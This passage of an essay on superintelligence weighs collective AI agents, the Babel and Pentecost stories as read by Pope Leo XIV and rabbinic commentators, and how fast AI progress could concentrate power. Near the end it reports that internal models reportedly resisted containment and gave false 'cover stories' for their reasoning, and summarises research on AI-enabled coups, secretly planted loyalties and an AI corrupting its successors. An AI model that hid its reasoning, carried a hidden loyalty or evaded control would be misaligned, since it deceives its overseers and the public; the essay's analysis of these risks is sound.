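Both groups were trained on correct solutions to the same problems, so the format seems to have mattered. The advantage also carried over to spotting false political headlines. But it was partly a head start, since a Qwen model trained on no worked solutions eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

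There is decent evidence that arguing back and forth helps small models with some kinds of problem. The Science essay goes further and says that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of models such as DeepSeek-R1. But the experiments that tested causation used models with three or eight billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the models' reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion.

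The step from there to a city of agents is even larger, because the study did not involve groups of separate agents. The results fit the single-mind picture quite well, since a developer trained one model, the model got better at reasoning, and whatever society it contains was a by-product.

### Does a bigger society think better?

Evans and colleagues' argument depends on larger groups of agents being more intelligent, which the network scientist Petter Holme doubts. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly reply to the essay, he points out that groups also make their members more stupid. He sees examples daily in public debate about AI, and he takes the falling returns to academic research as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. He suggests that collective intelligence may have outweighed collective stupidity for long enough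 to produce the knowledge that AI learned from, and that the two may now cancel out, but he doesn't claim to know. He would rather researchers investigated the question than kept arguing from human society, which AI agents may soon stop resembling.

In 2012, Hutter took a society of interacting agents to be the default scenario and asked what would happen if it received more and more computing power. If the society used the extra power to add members, each member would remain as intelligent as before. The larger society would probably invent things faster, and might as a whole undergo an intelligence explosion, "but not necessarily so". An ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but it isn't obvious that a colony's intelligence increases without limit as it grows. Hutter also saw no clear link between the number of people making a decision and the quality of the result.

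He did not expect such a society to be especially harmonious. Its members would compete for computing power, and those that most wanted it would tend to get it and multiply. Over time, the society would come to consist mainly of agents whose goal was to acquire more of it.

Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful about groups. They treat large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside bigger systems, new kinds of design and recursive self-improvement. Human groups do well because their members can work at the same time and know different things. So far, groups of AI agents benefit mostly from working at the same time, since their "specialists" are often the same general model with different instructions. Nobody knows how much near-identical agents can gain from talking to each other. Copies of one model probably share many blind spots,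 so a million of them might confidently agree on the same mistake.

### "We are the superintelligence"

The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research thinks superintelligence arrived thousands of years ago. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a November 2025 talk in which he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they can all do things that no person can do alone. He sees AI as another way of mapping and extending the relationships between people.

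Weyl's account of how these systems work rests on common knowledge, which means that people know something, know that others know it, and know that the others know they know. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, everybody can see that the emperor is naked, but nothing changes until a child laughs in public. Weyl also described Japanese factories after the Second World War, where workers improved their own part of the process once they had well-chosen information about the rest. An AI system separated from people would lack this kind of feedback, which Weyl thinks would make it dangerous and less useful. He told another audience that "we are the superintelligence", according to Columbia's Data Science Institute.

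This partly changes the subject, because superintelligence in the usual sense would have to surpass Weyl's examples. Existing institutions also can't grow the way AI could. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training a human researcher takes years, but a company that already had AI researchers might multiply them by 18 within hours by taking chips away from other work.

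Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, has a more detailed plan for keeping people involved. In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Tang contrasts a "vertical" singularity with a "horizontal" plurality, in which capability spreads across many small systems. The model is the kami of Japanese Shinto, a spirit that looks after one river or forest and does not try to run others. A local AI would have a fixed limit on its resources, an expiry date and an agreement not to expand. It would need fresh democratic approval to take on anything new. Local systems would handle whatever they could, and follow shared rules when their work overlapped.

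Tang's evidence comes from Taiwan's experience with deepfake advertisements for investment scams. The government sent text messages to 200,000 people to gather ideas. Then 447 citizens, chosen to represent the population, discussed the problem in 44 online groups, while AI systems transcribed the discussions and combined the proposals. The final package won more than 85 per cent support across party lines, and the legislature acted within months.

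That is an impressive use of AI to help people agree, but it doesn't test whether an AI with deliberate limits could compete with one without them. Readers of the published talk concentrated on that question. One argued that systems which seek power will tend to end up with more of it. Several powerful AIs might also find it worthwhile to make a deal to act as a single agent, leaving people out. Tang accepted that limited systems are at a disadvantage where attack is easier than defence, and replied that policy should aim to make defence easier. Another reader thought it far from certain that the AIs would merge, or merge quickly.

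### Many minds, few owners

Even if AI turns out to be a society of many minds, the people who control them could be few or many. DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters, so thousands of organisations can each run their own copy. OpenAI's most capable reasoning models may conduct the same kind of internal debate, but OpenAI keeps their parameters private and decides who may use the models and on what terms.

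A single company can also run a million agents. They might specialise, argue and trade with one another, and look very much like Evans and colleagues' city. But the company would choose their goals, and if it retrained the underlying model, all million could change their behaviour overnight.

Large collectives might even make central control easier. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can listen to only so many others. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee. The members of an AI collective could also be copies of one agent that exchange information very quickly, so a central planner could steer far more of them than any human manager could. Hutter contrasts his competitive society with a tightly controlled one that would be better described as a single organism. He thinks the controlled society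 could be more peaceful, but that it might reduce privacy, freedom and creativity.

Widespread use does not prove widespread control either. The sociologist Roger Burrows (2026) observes that AI is now spread throughout society while its ownership remains private and concentrated, and that government purchasing reinforces this pattern. A Babel outcome could therefore include billions of quarrelling agents, all working within limits that a few people had set.

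Evans and colleagues are concerned about concentrated power, so they want AI systems to check one another. But these checks require independence. In one of their examples, a labour department's AI audits a company's hiring software for discrimination. If the auditor and the hiring software ran on the same developer's model, they might share a single point of view despite their different roles.

### Who benefits from the talk?

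James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks that talk of superintelligence distracts from the question of control, and that this benefits AI companies. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he argues that AI executives present superintelligence as inevitable and dangerous, and themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it. He says this story helps them raise enormous sums and makes ordinary regulation look trivial. It also draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant electronic monitoring and content moderators who look at images of abuse so that AI can learn to filter them.

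O'Sullivan cites government priorities as part of his evidence. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, mentioned labour and civil rights, but its strictest requirements applied to very large models, and Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks. He also notes that since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. Such a promise can justify investment now, and the people making it are unlikely to be held to the date.

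Other critics make similar charges. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies to cigarette companies, which responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender calls the companies' warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power".

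But a claim can serve the person who makes it and still be true. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a companion page to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that nobody can find out what AI will do by arguing about executives' schemes. The worry is also older than the companies. Good raised the problem of control in 1965, half a century before OpenAI existed. In worldspiritsockpuppet's *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, Katja Grace recalls a 2016 survey of AI experts that she led, in which the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was already 5 per cent. David Krueger, one of the researchers behind the 25 interviews, made the same point to Canadian parliamentarians, according to openparliament.ca, although he allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate.

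The LessWrong post *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their …* argues that if talk of danger were good marketing, every company would use it, yet Meta's former chief scientist regularly mocked it. Companies would also use it most when they needed money, but Amodei published a very optimistic essay in 2024, while Anthropic was raising funds. This is a fair answer to the claim that fear sells but a poor one to O'Sullivan, because an optimistic essay about immensely powerful AI can attract investors too.

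A speaker's interests are still a reason to want independent evidence, and some now exists. In December 2025, O'Sullivan could call superintelligence purely theoretical. It still doesn't exist, but AI has since produced proofs of major mathematical results that a computer can check line by line, so some of the companies' claims about AI's power have support. Their claims about how fast their AI is improving are harder to check, because Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence before publication.

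None of these replies addresses O'Sullivan's political argument about who gets to decide what kinds of AI exist. That argument doesn't depend on the companies being wrong about superintelligence, and it becomes more urgent if they are right. O'Sullivan compares AI with transport, pointing out that people can debate where the roads should go without knowing how an engine works.

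## What do Babel and Pentecost mean, and who applies them to AI?

Much like O'Sullivan, religious writers on AI ask who decides what to build and for whose benefit. Many start from the story of Babel, and some from Pentecost. Both stories are short and contain details that complicate the lessons people usually draw from them.

### One language, one tower

The story of Babel takes up nine verses of Genesis. All people speak one language. They settle on a plain in Shinar, learn to bake bricks, and decide to build a city and a tower that reaches the heavens, because they want to make a name for themselves and fear being scattered across the earth. God comes down to look and says that this is only the beginning, and that "nothing that they propose to do will now be impossible for them". God confuses their language so that they no longer understand one another, and scatters them. They stop building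 the city, which is named Babel because it sounds like the Hebrew word for "confuse".

The nine verses of the Babel story don't explain what the builders did wrong, though people often read it as a warning against pride. The builders may have been trying to rival God, or they may have offended him by staying in one place, since he had told people earlier in Genesis to fill the earth. God's remark comes closest to the idea of an intelligence explosion, because in it a first success seems to make everything else possible. But the builders are powerful because they all work together, not because they are becoming more intelligent.

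The story has no tyrant either. The builders talk to one another and agree on a plan. Later readers, including the first-century Jewish historian Josephus, put a ruler called Nimrod in charge. A Babel outcome for AI is partly one in which a few people impose their direction on everyone else, and that part comes more from later interpretation than from Genesis. The original story fits a different worry, that everyone might willingly adopt the same system.

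### One message, many languages

The story of Pentecost comes from the Acts of the Apostles, a New Testament book about the first Christians. Pentecost is the Greek name for Shavuot, a Jewish harvest festival fifty days after Passover. The followers of Jesus are together in Jerusalem when they hear a sound like a violent wind. Flames settle on each of them, and they begin to speak in other languages.

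A crowd of Jews and converts to Judaism gathers, from places as far apart as Parthia, in present-day Iran, and Rome. Each person hears the apostles in his or her own language. Some are amazed, while others think the speakers are drunk. The apostle Peter replies that it is only nine in the morning. About 3,000 people join the group that day, and its members begin to share their possessions.

Most of the crowd could probably have got by in Greek or Aramaic, the region's common languages. If so, the miracle was not strictly necessary to convey the message, but it let visitors hear strangers speak to them in the languages they used at home.

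### Was diversity the punishment?

Christians pair the two stories because people who share a language stop understanding one another at Babel, while people with different languages understand the same speakers in Jerusalem. The writer of Acts describes the crowd's bewilderment with a form of the verb used for the confusion of languages in the ancient Greek translation of Genesis. In a fourth-century sermon, the bishop Gregory of Nazianzus compared the two events and praised both, Babel for breaking up a wicked agreement and Pentecost for bringing people into a good one. Some churches still read the Babel story at Pentecost.

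Church Life Journal's *The Mystery of Language and the Mystery of Pentecost* explains why Jewish and Christian scholars have resisted the simplest version of the pairing, in which many languages were the punishment and unity is the cure. The ancient philosopher Philo of Alexandria was annoyed by fellow Jewish scholars who asked why God would take away something as useful as mutual understanding. They argued that the punishment hadn't worked, because people went on doing wrong afterwards, and that learning another people's language was one of the best ways to make peace. They compared Babel with a Greek fable in which all animals speak one language until they foolishly ask for immortality.

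Other readers saw the new languages as a gain. The medieval scholar Alcuin of York wrote that God "created nothing new" at Babel, apparently meaning that every language recombines the same basic sounds. On this view, language could always have taken many forms. Ancient rabbis found permission in Genesis to translate the Torah, the first five books of the Bible, into Greek. Jews in exile learned their captors' languages and developed new religious ideas in them.

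The details of Acts support these readers. The apostles speak the languages of the crowd, although giving everyone the same language would have been the obvious cure if having many were the problem. The Church Life Journal essay emphasises that this is no "imperial unity" under Greek or Latin. Judea appears in the list of the visitors' homelands, so even the local language is only one among many. Later in Acts, Paul tells an audience in Athens that God spread the nations across the earth so that they would look for him. The essay concludes that diversity was the "medicine" and not the punishment.

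This argument is strong for languages but weaker for other differences. The visitors already shared a religion, they all heard the same message, and Peter urged them to accept it. An AI company could imitate this outwardly by teaching a model one set of values and having it express them in a hundred languages. A Pentecost outcome for AI, in which groups also keep their own purposes, therefore requires more than the miracle in Acts.

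Understanding one another did not guarantee the first Christians a fair share either. Four chapters after Pentecost, the Greek-speaking members complain that their widows are being overlooked when the community hands out food. The apostles ask the community to choose seven men to take over the distribution. All seven have Greek names, so the neglected group probably gained control of it.

### Pope Leo's two building sites

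The most prominent use of Babel for AI is in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), the first encyclical, or major teaching letter, of Pope Leo XIV. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) describes the encyclical's subject as safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Pope Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the letter in which the Catholic Church responded to industrial capitalism. The Vatican published it ten days later.

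Leo opens with a choice between building another Tower of Babel and rebuilding Jerusalem as Nehemiah did. Pentecost is not one of the options. In the Book of Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court returns to the ruined city and organises the repair of its walls. One chapter lists who repaired which part, including priests, goldsmiths, perfume-makers, merchants, and a local ruler with his daughters. Several people repair the stretch in front of their own houses, and the work is finished in 52 days.

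*In ‘Magnifica Humanitas,’ Pope Leo proposes synodality to the whole world* (Del Brocco, 2026) explains that Leo's Babel is a civilisation driven by concentration, self-sufficiency and technical mastery. Its people seek greatness through power and efficiency, and lose their fellowship with one another. Leo writes that Babel shows the limits of any project that "arises from self-affirmation" and "sacrifices human dignity for efficiency". "Synodality" in the title is the Catholic term for a way of running the Church in which members listen to one another and work out together what to do.

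Babel reflects what Leo's predecessor, Pope Francis, called the "technocratic paradigm", the habit of letting efficiency, control and profit alone shape decisions. *Building Babel or Rebuilding Jerusalem*, published by ICLRS, a centre for the study of law and religion, traces the idea to *Laudato Si'*, Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. Leo warns that technology then becomes "the standard by which everything is judged". He considers this a deeper problem than any particular AI system, so replacing one model with a better one would not solve it.

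ICLRS calls the contrast between Babel and Jerusalem the theological key to the encyclical. On this reading, the contrast lets Leo avoid both enthusiasm for AI and fear of it, and ask "whose city is being built, and for whom?" That question is as relevant to slow progress as to an intelligence explosion, and it doesn't depend on whether AI ever reaches superintelligence.

The theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) applied it to the AI industry at the encyclical's launch. She said that the power to innovate, which traditionally belonged to states, is now concentrated in a few wealthy private actors, who risk becoming "a new imperium". In her view, AI systems are more than tools because they carry cultures and moral assumptions, as do the languages they learn from. But the public has little chance to examine the cultures of the companies that make them.

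The historical part of this claim is too simple, because private companies also drove much of the industrial revolution, and their power over workers was one reason for *Rerum Novarum*. The point about public scrutiny is stronger, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's published evidence showed.

Leo preached on Pentecost the day before the encyclical came out. CNS's *Holy Spirit opens doors of peace, truth and forgiveness, pope says* (2026) quotes him as calling Pentecost a covenant between God and "all the peoples of the world". He said the Holy Spirit turns fear and confusion into communion.

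For a letter about technology, though, Nehemiah is the more practical model, because the people of Jerusalem divide up the work of rebuilding the wall and each group is responsible for its part, whereas the apostles receive their new abilities as a gift and have no say in how it works. If a company gave everyone access to a superintelligent AI but kept all the decisions to itself, the result might look like Pentecost to its users, but they would not share responsibility for it as Nehemiah's builders did for the wall.

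### The trouble with Nehemiah

Chopra-McGowan (2026) objects that Leo's encyclical treats Babel and Nehemiah as moral opposites, while the biblical traditions "resist such neat binaries". The article, *What ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ misunderstood about The Tower of Babel, Nehemiah and A.I.*, was published by the Jesuit magazine *America*.

The Book of Nehemiah offers much to support such an objection. Nehemiah's project depends on an empire, since the Persian king permits it and supplies timber. Nehemiah tells the leaders of neighbouring peoples that they have no share in Jerusalem. In the last chapter, he meets Jewish men who have married women from Ashdod, Ammon and Moab, and whose children can't speak the language of Judah. He curses the men, beats some of them and pulls out their hair.

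Other parts of the Bible support the opposite view. Church Life Journal notes that Jewish communities came to read the Book of Ruth at Shavuot, the festival on which the Pentecost story takes place. Ruth is from Moab too, but her marriage to an Israelite makes her an ancestor of King David.

Someone defending Nehemiah could reply that his small community, living under foreign rule, might have lost its language altogether. Protecting a minority language also helps keep the world diverse. Leo's comparison still has a problem, though, because the wall is a poor picture of how to treat outsiders, even if it is a good one of how to share work. A group of countries or companies could divide control of AI fairly among themselves and still shut out everyone else.

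### What the rabbis saw in the tower

In *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw*, privacy experts Polonetsky and Tene (2026) take Pope Leo's choice of the Babel story seriously, but they think the usual reading of it as a warning against pride misses much of its meaning. They draw three lessons from Jewish commentary.

The first lesson is about treating people as means to an end. In an early medieval retelling, the tower is so high that carrying a brick to the top takes a year. The builders keep working when a man falls to his death, but they sit down and weep when a brick falls, because replacing it will take another year. Polonetsky and Tene see the same priorities in companies that treat displaced workers as costs to eliminate, and in weapons that choose their own targets. This lesson applies even without superintelligence, and it is close to O'Sullivan's complaint that talk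 of the distant future draws attention away from the people AI already harms.

Polonetsky and Tene also cite Yuval Levin, who responded to the encyclical with Psalm 115. The psalm describes idols that have mouths but can't speak, and warns that their makers will become like them. They think the modern danger is that people who build machines with intelligence but no compassion may start to think of judgement as computation and of persons as data.

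Their second lesson is about the concentration of power. The builders were afraid of being scattered, so they gathered everyone into one city under one name. The medieval commentator Nachmanides saw this as reversing God's original blessing to spread out and fill the earth. Jonathan Sacks, a former chief rabbi in Britain, read the story as the Bible's first criticism of empire. On his reading, God had always intended a world of many nations and languages, and the scattering returned people to that plan.

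Polonetsky and Tene argue that two governments, about six companies and a handful of individuals now hold most of the computing power, money and talent that will shape AI. They would give the final say over AI to law and democratic institutions, not engineers. But they are wary of a single global framework because they expect it would impose largely Western values on countries with very different needs. They think the differences between national rules may be the last safeguard against any one company or country deciding the future for everybody.

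To show how deeply Jewish law distrusted uniformity, they describe an ancient rule for death-penalty trials. If every judge voted to convict, the court acquitted the defendant. The rabbis assumed that a court without a dissenter had stopped thinking. A unanimous panel of AI agents copied from one model would deserve similar suspicion.

Different national rules are a less reliable safeguard than Polonetsky and Tene suggest. They could prevent one bad rule from applying everywhere, and countries could learn from one another's mistakes. But if a dangerous AI system can act across borders, a strict law in one country won't protect its people from a system built in another. Nehemiah's wall had the same weakness, since a gap in any family's section would leave the whole city exposed.

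The third lesson concerns the confusion of languages, which Polonetsky and Tene interpret as a loss of shared meaning. The medieval commentator Rashi passed on a story in which one builder asks for an axe, another mishears and hands him a shovel, and the first attacks him. Advanced AI could cause a similar breakdown without divine punishment. If AI systems designed and ran institutions, markets and infrastructure, these might work efficiently in ways that people could understand no better than ants understand a bond market. People could not correct such a world or meaningfully consent to it.

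This lesson is the most closely connected of the three to an intelligence explosion. Patel has argued that AI companies will value a better training method even if nobody can explain why it works. If AI systems find thousands of such methods, and each generation builds on the last, human understanding could fall behind even while each step looks like an improvement.

People already depend on many things they don't understand, such as bond markets, but somebody usually understands each part well enough to investigate when it fails. Automatic checking can sometimes replace this understanding, as it does for mathematical proofs, but nobody can write an automatic test for whether a court or a labour market is fair.

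The concentration represented by Babel's tower and the incoherence represented by its confusion of languages could also occur together. A single company might control an enormous number of AI systems whose work its staff no longer understood.

### Who brings Pentecost into it?

The media theorist Marshall McLuhan applied Babel and Pentecost to computers in *Understanding Media* (1964), long before today's AI. He suggested that language, which divides people, might have been the Tower of Babel. He saw in computers the promise of instant translation between all languages, and with it "a Pentecostal condition of universal understanding and unity". He thought the next step might be to bypass languages in favour of a shared consciousness.

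McLuhan's first step, translation, resembles Pentecost because people keep their languages. His second step, in which nobody would need a language of their own, is closer to the world before Babel, or even beyond it. People enthusiastic about AI translation can overlook that helping people with different ways of thinking understand one another is a different aim from removing those differences.

*Artificial Intelligence, Catholic Church, Pope Leo XIV, Magnifica Humanitas*, a recent piece on the small religious website The Word This Week, finds "striking" parallels between the AI revolution and the day of Pentecost. It likens AI to the Spirit, as a kind of atmosphere in which people now live, and presents the technology as a reflection of the human search for unity. For a religious reader, the comparison risks encouraging idolatry, since AI is a commercial product and the Spirit in Acts is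 not. Polonetsky and Tene use the psalm about idols to warn against trusting a human product in this way.

Church Life Journal's essay pairs Babel and Pentecost but doesn't discuss AI. Polonetsky and Tene discuss machines more capable than people, but not machines that improve themselves, and they leave Pentecost out. Applying both stories to an intelligence explosion means combining arguments that these writers made separately.

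The stories can help describe who might benefit if AI improved itself at an accelerating rate, but they can't help predict whether it will. Church Life Journal connects the flames of Pentecost with an Easter hymn about a candle, whose fire can be divided into many flames without growing dimmer. Software can be shared in the same way, since copying an open-weight model leaves the original intact, but a chip that is busy with one group's work can't do another's at the same time. Even if everyone had a copy of the same superintelligent model, those with the most chips could get far more out of it.

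### Four questions for any AI future

Together, the stories suggest four questions that apply whether AI progress is fast or slow.

**Who builds?** Everyone at Babel works on one project, while the people of Jerusalem each repair their own section of the city wall. Today a few frontier developers build the most capable AI models, though many other organisations build products on top of them. AI is also becoming a builder, which has no parallel in either story. Claude, for example, already writes most of Anthropic's code.

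The people who do the work may have no say in the plan. In the rabbinic story, the labourers who carried bricks up the tower had little influence over how high it should go. Similarly, millions of people might use an AI system, adapt it to their needs and even supply its training data, while a few executives decide what the next version will be like.

Languages are the easiest differences between groups to count, but a group can keep its language and still lose its own way of making decisions. This could happen without force if people everywhere found the same AI's advice convenient and gradually came to agree with it. Tang has proposed small AI systems accountable to local communities as one way to prevent this.

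Developers work hard on getting AI to understand people, but that doesn't guarantee that people will understand the AI or one another. Suppose two neighbours who share no language talk through an AI translator. They may get on better than ever, but neither can check what the other said. If the AI translated "axe" as "shovel", by mistake or because its owner wanted them to quarrel, they would probably blame each other.

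## How could fast progress concentrate power?

An intelligence explosion could concentrate power by turning a head start of a few months into a huge advantage. Whoever held that advantage could also depend less on other people's work and consent. At the end of 2026 the leading developers are closely matched, and their nearest followers are only months behind. This is evidence against concentration, but a gap of a few months matters more the faster AI improves.

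### What a six-month lead is worth

Imagine two developers whose AI follows the same growth equation, dA/dt = kA^p, with k = 0.7 a year. Both start from A = 1, but the follower starts six months later, so it reaches every level six months after the leader. The table gives the leader's capability divided by the follower's:

| Time since the leader started | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
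| 6 months | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| 3 years | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.77 |
| 5 years | 1.23 | 1.42 | 2.9 |
| 6 years | 1.21 | 1.42 | 6.1 |
| 7 years | 1.20 | 1.42 | about 1,800 |

If growth is exponential (p = 1), the leader's level stays at about 1.4 times the other's. If growth is slower than exponential (p = 0.8), this ratio shrinks, but the difference between the two levels still rises from 0.4 to 2.7 by the fifth year. If growth is faster than exponential (p = 1.2), the ratio doubles to about 2.9 by the fifth year and doubles again within the next year.

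The follower is six months behind in every cell of the table. A leader's advantage can therefore keep growing even when its lead in months stays the same. Ord expects self-improvement to make a winner-take-all contest more likely because it widens the gap in this way.

The figure for the seventh year is the least realistic, because the accelerating curve would reach infinity only about seven weeks later. If rounds of improvement have a minimum length, growth becomes exponential again before that point and the ratio stops rising, though it could still settle at a high level. For example, if weekly rounds each add 10 per cent, a six-month lead produces a ratio of 12.

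The example also assumes that the two developers don't affect each other, which is false in practice. The follower can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, or train a model on answers from the leader's public model. A thief who copied the leader's parameters could eliminate most of the lead in a day. Rivals also share suppliers, so a better chip tends to reach several of them at about the same time.

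Other effects favour the leader. A better model can bring in more revenue, which buys more chips and attracts better staff. The follower then improves more slowly and falls further behind in time as well as in capability. Some kinds of copying also lose value as progress speeds up, because the knowledge a researcher brings to a new company may be several generations old within a few months.

### Keeping the best model inside

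A follower can learn much less from a model it never gets to use. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release them.

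Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and pointed to a recent delay in training a model. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The sources are anonymous and readers can't measure the gap they describe, but some evidence of it is public. As Mills notes, Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, came from a research version of Claude that the company has not released.

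A company can keep a model unreleased without having a large hidden lead. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had no plans to release, though its staff were already using it heavily in August for coding, work with agents and producing data. The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell, and that this one was a smaller improvement than Claude Mythos had been earlier in the year.

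Even routine internal use of an unreleased model gives a company's researchers a better model than everyone else has, including researchers at universities and smaller companies. If that model also speeds up the development of its successor, the gap between the two groups can grow without any announcement.

Holding a model back costs money, which limits how long a company can do it. According to Mills, a company could get round this by keeping the model internal and selling products built with it, for example in science, mathematics or business. The company would then earn revenue and society would get some of the benefits. But customers would depend on the developer to choose the model's uses, and the developer would miss some that customers would find if they could use the model directly.

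A developer can also withhold some of a model's abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided in September to release its Astra model broadly but to give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities at first. This is a sensible way to treat a tool that could break into hospitals and banks, but it also means that a private company decides who counts as trusted. A cautious decision can therefore concentrate power even when the company's motives are good.

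### Chips and money

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, expressed as a number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90 per cent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
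| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years, and few organisations can pay for growth like that. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

Unequal resources could matter much more than an early start, even without an explosion. In Jones's model, the k in the growth equation is proportional to C^λ, where C is computing power and λ allows for duplicated work. OpenAI had about 2.8 times as many chips as SpaceXAI, which would make its k about 1.7 times as large if λ is 0.5. If two developers with this difference start level, growth is exponential, and the smaller one's k is 0.7, then after five years the larger one is ahead by a factor of 11. A six-month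 head start gave a factor of 1.4. The calculation assumes that both developers spend the same share of their chips on research and that the larger one always has 2.8 times as many chips.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's.

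These arrangements give some companies control over computing power that their competitors use. Google competes with Anthropic and also rents chips to it. SpaceX has its own AI developer but rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. A supplier that refused to renew a contract could slow down even the developer with the best model. This limits the developers' power, but the suppliers are also a small group of very large companies.

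No single developer is close to controlling the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding chips faster than the world as a whole.

China is further evidence that AI progress doesn't depend only on chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. Yet the best open-weight model in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese and close to the public frontier. Its developer may have benefited from published research and rented chips, so this doesn't show that a country could keep up if others cut off both.

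### When other people's work is no longer needed

People who want to rule have usually needed many others to cooperate. In March 1920, troops supporting the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp occupied Berlin and declared a new German government. Workers across the country went on strike, and senior civil servants refused to carry out orders. Kapp could not make the state function, and he gave up after four days.

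AI that could do the work of the strikers and civil servants would weaken this kind of resistance. Most people have leverage because others need things from them, such as labour, taxes and military service. A government that drew most of its income from a few AI companies would have less reason to fear a strike or a tax revolt. Political scientists have long debated whether oil wealth has a similar effect, since rulers who rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes.

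Fully automating an economy would probably take much longer than automating AI research, because power stations, farms and armies depend on physical work. People would also keep their votes and legal rights, but rights need someone to enforce them and are safer when the people who hold them can also cause disruption.

The change could come first inside the AI companies, where staff now have unusual leverage. Fortune (2026) reported in September on Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly about the risks the companies were taking. He said more senior employees tended to be more worried. The companies have to take such people seriously while they need them to build the next model. If AI did most of the research, a resignation would hurt a company much less, and fewer people would know enough to warn anyone.

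### Seizing power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how a small group might exploit this change. They mainly argue that coups have needed human cooperation, which advanced AI could replace. They are most concerned about heads of government, military leaders and heads of AI companies, who would have the best access to the technology. They identify three sources of danger.

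One way fast progress could concentrate power is through AI that is openly loyal to a leader. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials may resign or leak documents when a president ignores the constitution. If a government replaced them with AI systems that obeyed only the person at the top, that person could act illegally without persuading anybody. This could happen without the systems malfunctioning.

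A secret loyalty is harder to notice, because an AI system could appear to serve all its users properly while covertly favouring one person or group. Somebody with enough access to the training process might plant one, and the developer might then sell the system to many companies and government departments. If AI systems also built their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. Ord similarly worries that, during recursive self-improvement, a single AI with bad goals could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it.

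The remaining danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. They could put the equivalent of thousands of experts to work on a plan while their opponents had ordinary staff and weaker models. A growing lead, secret internal models and a large stock of chips would matter most here, since together they could give one group abilities that nobody outside it knew about.

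Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a future possibility. No current AI system could replace an army or a civil service, and a group that tried to use one this way would face many practical obstacles. But their argument about secret loyalties has become more plausible. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false "cover story" for it. If developers can't reliably tell why a model acts as it does, an auditor would struggle to find a loyalty that an insider had concealed.

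The same weakness should worry the plotters. They would be giving AI systems enough power to take over a country and trusting them to hand it back. If those systems had goals of their own, the plotters would have few ways to regain control, because they would already have pushed aside the human soldiers and officials.

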